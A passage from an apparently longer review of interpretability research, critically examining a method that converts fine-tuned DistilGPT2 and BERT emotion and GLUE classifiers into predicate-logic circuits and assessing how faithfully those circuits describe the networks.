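The token rules haven't been tested with the kind of replacement that Hayes and colleagues used. Friedman and colleagues changed the texts but didn't run GPT-2 with the rules in place of a head, so their results don't show how much the model depends on the features the rules describe. A replacement test would have to account for competition between rules, which a simple list of skip-grams ignores. Both teams hope eventually to describe whole models, a goal that other researchers have pursued by converting a fine-tuned classifier into logic.

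## A fine-tuned classifier rewritten as predicate logic

The programs and token rules above describe parts of a model one head at a time. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) converts whole fine-tuned classifiers into circuits of true-or-false predicates that run in place of the network. (A different team wrote the bracket study.) The conversion is close to the idea of matching a fine-tuned model's heads with rules over predicates, because it gives every head an explicit condition for which tokens it attends to.

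They used DistilGPT2, a small left-to-right model, and the first six layers of BERT-base. Both have 12 heads per layer. They fine-tuned each on five classification tasks and converted the resulting networks separately. The main task, from *TweetEval* (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020), is to decide whether a tweet expresses anger, joy, sadness or optimism. The dataset has 3,257 training tweets and 1,421 test tweets.

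### One layer of the circuit

The circuit represents each token by a state and a word code instead of a vector. The state can change from layer to layer, while the word code depends only on the token itself. Ordinary tokens have 64 possible states and 256 possible word codes, so many words share a code. The readout token, from which the network reads its final answer, has its own code and 16 possible states. In DistilGPT2, this token is a marker at the end of the tweet.

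A layer then works as follows:

1. For each head, small tables convert the reading token's state into one of 16 query codes. They convert the other token's state and word code into two key codes, also with 16 possible values each.
2. The head either selects the other token or doesn't, depending on these codes and the positions of the two tokens. There are no attention weights, so all selected tokens count equally.
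3. For every head and every state or word code, the circuit records whether the head selects at least one token that has it, and whether it selects at least two.
4. Rules over these predicates and the token's own state determine its next state. An invented example is "if the token is in state 12 and head 3 selects a token in state 40, it moves to state 5".

In the last layer, the predicates that hold for the readout token contribute whole-number votes for and against each class. The classifier outputs the class with the highest total.

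Selection is a predicate with two places, since it relates a reading token *i* to another token *j*. The predicates in the third step therefore have a form familiar from logic:

$$\exists j:\; \mathrm{Sel}_h(i,j) \wedge \mathrm{code}_x(j)$$

This means "there is a token that head *h* selects and that has word code *x*". The rules in the fourth step replace everything else in the layer, including the values, $W_O$ and the feed-forward network, so the circuit has no separate description of what each head copies.

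Li and colleagues build the circuit from the last layer down. At each layer, they sort the network's own vectors into states, keeping the distinctions the layers above need, and fit the tables and rules to those states. Once all six layers are done, they refit the rules on the states the complete circuit produces, because mistakes in lower layers change the upper layers' inputs.

### One tweet, vote by vote

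The paper works through the tweet "So exhausted I could cry", followed by a crying emoji. The DistilGPT2 circuit correctly classifies it as sadness, which gets 495 more votes than joy. In the last layer, 61 predicates hold for the readout token. The three that favour sadness over joy most strongly all concern tokens that head 0 selects.

| Predicate | Sadness | Joy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
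| Head 0 selects a token with the code of "exhausted", "feel", "feeling" and "alone" | +75 | −19 | 94 |
| Head 0 selects a token with the code of "cry", "bad" and "lack" | +37 | −50 | 87 |
| Head 0 selects a token in the state of "exhausted", "heart", "miss" and "lost" | +79 | −3 | 82 |
| The other 58 predicates and the fixed starting votes | | | 232 |

The three predicates account for just over half of the margin. Two of them hold because of the same word, "exhausted", which counts once through its code and again through its state.

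Head 0 selects every token in this tweet, so "Head 0 selects a token with this code" means only that the tweet contains a word from a certain group. The example is easy to read but doesn't show the head selecting some tokens over others.

States may not add much to this either. An ordinary token normally moves to whichever state most often follows its current one, and the rules only specify exceptions. In one DistilGPT2 circuit, the next-state rules for all six layers contain 1,436 conditions, while the final vote uses 2,262 predicates. For most tokens, the state in the last layer may depend on little more than the word and its position.

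### Comparing scores or applying a rule

The circuit comes in two versions, which differ in how heads select tokens. In one, called order selection, a head adds whole numbers from its tables and selects every token whose total is within 3 of the highest. If the totals are 9, 7 and 4, it selects the first two tokens. The tables approximate the network's attention, and a gap of 3 corresponds to about 22% of the highest attention weight.

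In rule selection, each head has a learned if-then rule instead. Li and colleagues mark the tokens whose weight in the network's own attention is at least about 22% of the highest weight, then learn rules that predict these marks from the codes and positions. The rules for all 72 heads of a DistilGPT2 circuit contain 757 conditions, an average of about 10.5 per head.

Both versions are meant to select the same tokens, but a rule applies to only one pair of tokens at a time. A token with a total of 7 should be selected when the highest total is 9 but not when the highest total is 12. A rule about only that token and the reading token can't distinguish these cases, because the highest total depends on the other tokens in the tweet.

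The table gives the accuracy of both versions in percent, averaged over five conversions. Four of the tasks come from the *GLUE* collection (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018). Their labels show whether a sentence from a film review is positive (SST-2), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), whether two news sentences do (MRPC), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). The bag of words adds up a weight for each word piece and ignores word order.

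| | Emotion | SST-2 | QQP | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DistilGPT2** | 74.7 | 88.3 | 80.1 | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| Order selection | 67.7 | 77.7 | 70.7 | 67.1 | 67.0 |
| Rule selection | 56.4 | 69.9 | 65.9 | 65.6 | 68.7 |
| Bag of words | 64.0 | 76.3 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 62.9 |
| **BERT, six layers** | 80.0 | 86.4 | 81.6 | 80.9 | 75.7 |
| Order selection | 71.1 | 78.8 | 70.5 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| Rule selection | 61.8 | 74.7 | 65.6 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
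| Bag of words | 63.8 | 77.4 | 67.5 | 64.7 | 64.0 |

We can learn little from accuracy on the last two tasks, because none of the circuits does better than always giving the more common answer. Wang and colleagues report that 68% of the MRPC pairs have the same meaning, and according to *SqueezeBERT* (2020), 69% of the CoLA validation sentences, which are used as the test set here, are grammatical.

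On the other three tasks, the rule-selection circuit, in which every head follows a rule, is less accurate for both networks than the bag of words, which has no attention. The rules that the method found therefore can't be a good account of what the heads contribute, though the heads might follow better rules that it didn't find.

Most of the loss probably comes from how the rules select tokens, since order selection groups words the same way but scores 11 points higher on emotion with DistilGPT2. The rule-selection circuit also has only 276 predicates for its vote, compared with 2,262 for order selection, perhaps because many heads' rules select few tokens or none.

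Order selection beats the bag of words on these three tasks. On emotion it recovers about a third of DistilGPT2's lead over the bag of words and almost half of BERT's. Attention may not account for the whole gain, because the circuit also gets its word groups from a network pretrained on a large body of text, while the bag of words learns only from the task's examples. Barbieri and colleagues found that a simple classifier with word vectors from 60 million tweets barely outperformed one without them on emotion, so knowledge about words may not fully explain the gain either. A bag of the circuit's word codes would be a better control.

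### Merging predicates that hold together

A circuit with thousands of predicates contains many that nearly always hold together. Li and colleagues measure the overlap of two predicates as the number of cases in which both hold, divided by the number in which at least one does. If the overlap is at least 0.95 on both the examples used for fitting and a held-out fifth, Li and colleagues merge the two predicates and keep the more frequent one.

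In the unbalanced set of kinship stories, 450 stories contained both "father" and "brother", and 100 contained only one of them. The overlap is 450/550, or about 0.82, so the method would keep the two predicates separate. If 488 stories contained both words and 24 contained only one, the overlap would be 488/512, or about 0.953, and the method would treat "father" and "brother" as the same predicate.

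Merging keeps the circuit small and reduces accuracy only slightly on similar data. However, it chooses between similar rules by keeping the more common one, whether or not the network uses it. If the network responds to "brother" but "father" is slightly more common, the circuit's rule will mention "father". This mistake can't be detected from the data when the two words always occur together. Even when a few examples contain only one of the words, the method doesn't use them to choose the rule.

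Predicates that overlap by just under 0.95 stay separate, but which of them ends up in a rule can still be arbitrary. The learning procedure builds a rule one condition at a time and adds whichever helps most, so a tiny difference in the sample can decide between two nearly identical predicates. In the final vote, the fitting method penalises large votes, so it tends to spread the weight across overlapping predicates instead of choosing one, as it may have done with the code and state of "exhausted". The size of a vote is therefore a poor guide to how much the network relies on a predicate.

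The method also doesn't constrain the circuit's output for combinations of predicates that never occur in the data, and it is biased toward short rules. In the bracket study, every training string with equal counts was also properly nested. A conversion fitted on those strings could therefore produce the simpler equal-count rule even if the model had learned the nesting rule, unless the states happened to preserve the difference.

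### Whether the circuit describes the network

Li and colleagues write that the conversion provides "a block-by-block account" of the network. They also say, correctly, that a reading of the circuit is exact for every decision the circuit makes. But that reading explains the network only to the extent that the circuit and the network work alike.

One reason for doubt is that they fit the circuit only on training examples that the network classifies correctly. This leaves out 225 of the 3,257 tweets for DistilGPT2 and only 10 for BERT. Leaving these tweets out raised the accuracy of one order-selection circuit for DistilGPT2 from 66.4% to 68.3%, but lowered its agreement with the network from 72.0% to 71.0%. They also chose the rule learner's settings by accuracy, not by agreement with the network. These choices are sensible for building a good classifier, but someone who wants to understand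 a network usually wants to know why it makes mistakes.

The circuits reproduce the network's mistakes less reliably than its correct answers. On SST-2, the published averages imply that the order-selection circuit gives DistilGPT2's answer for 83% of the sentences that DistilGPT2 gets right, but for only 61% of those it gets wrong, where chance would be 50%. Some of this difference would probably remain whichever examples the researchers used for fitting, because the sentences that DistilGPT2 gets wrong are hard.

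On the emotion task, the predicate logic version with order selection agrees with DistilGPT2 on 71% of the tweets overall and with BERT on 75%. With rule selection, the figures are 58% for DistilGPT2 and 63% for BERT. The bag-of-words model agrees with DistilGPT2 on 65% of the tweets and with BERT on 69%, so much of the agreement can be achieved without knowing what the heads do.

The strongest evidence for the circuit comes from 2,000 tweets that Li and colleagues took from other tasks. Order selection agreed with the two networks on about 62% and 63% of these tweets, while the bag of words agreed on only 43% and 47%. The circuit has clearly captured something about the networks that the bag of words has not, though the word groups could explain part of this advantage, since they cover words that never appear in the training tweets. Rule selection agreed with both networks on 48%, only slightly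 more than the bag of words.

Earlier work gives reason to expect a drop in agreement on unfamiliar text. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) simplified the attention in small models trained on brackets. When they replaced each query and key with the nearest of a few typical ones, the simplified models matched the originals well on familiar bracket structures but less well on new ones. Making attention all-or-nothing made little difference except on deeper nesting, where the simplified models did slightly better than the originals. The circuits use both kinds of simplification.

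#### Layer by layer

The conversion starts at the top layer and works down, so it can stop after any layer and leave the network's remaining layers unchanged. The table shows the results for order selection as percent agreement with the network, averaged over the five tasks.

| Layers converted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 92.6 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 82.6 | 77.1 | 73.7 |
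| BERT, six layers | 91.6 | 87.8 | 83.7 | 78.8 | 77.6 | 76.1 |

The high agreement after rewriting only the last layer is less impressive than it looks, because the other five layers are unchanged and the vectors they pass on may already contain most of the answer. The figures also measure agreement only on the final answer. Li and colleagues don't report how closely each head's selections match the network's attention, the comparison that Hayes and colleagues made for their programs.

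The paper does prove that the errors of the layers "add rather than compound". A layer of the circuit fails when, given the correct states, it doesn't produce the states that the layer above needs. The circuit's overall error rate is at most the sum of the failure rates of its six layers and the final vote. But the paper doesn't report these rates, and a layer fails if even one token in the text gets a wrong state that matters. If each of the seven rates were 15%, the upper bound would be 105%, which guarantees nothing.

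#### Other circuits that fit

Even if a circuit always agreed with the network, other circuits might too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched a tiny network that computes whether exactly one of two inputs is true. It had two hidden layers of three units each and no attention. They found 85 parts of the network that each did the whole task perfectly, and the units of each part could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. Larger networks generally had more such explanations.

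Méloux and colleagues tested two different algorithms by changing the units' activity, and both matched the network perfectly, so the interventions couldn't distinguish between them. They point out that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control a network. The circuits' imperfect agreement leaves even more room for other explanations.

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) avoids this gap between network and description by training transformers that are readable from the start. Each basic head applies a predicate to one property of the reading token and one property of each other token, then attends to a single token. After training, the researchers translate the whole network into a Python program that behaves identically. The method requires training a new network, so it can't explain an existing one such as DistilGPT2.

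A first check of the converted circuits could compare the five that Li and colleagues made from each network. These differ only in random choices during the conversion, yet the accuracy of rule selection for BERT on emotion has a standard deviation of 5 points. Li and colleagues don't report whether the five circuits use similar rules. If the main reason for an answer is "exhausted" in one circuit and the emoji in another, at least one of the circuits is a poor guide to the network.

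The paper also reports no interventions on the networks themselves. A simple test would be to stop head 0 in DistilGPT2's last layer from attending to "exhausted" in the tweet about crying, then measure how much the score for sadness falls compared with the score for joy. Repeating this with other heads and words would show whether the votes in the circuit predict which changes affect the scores most.
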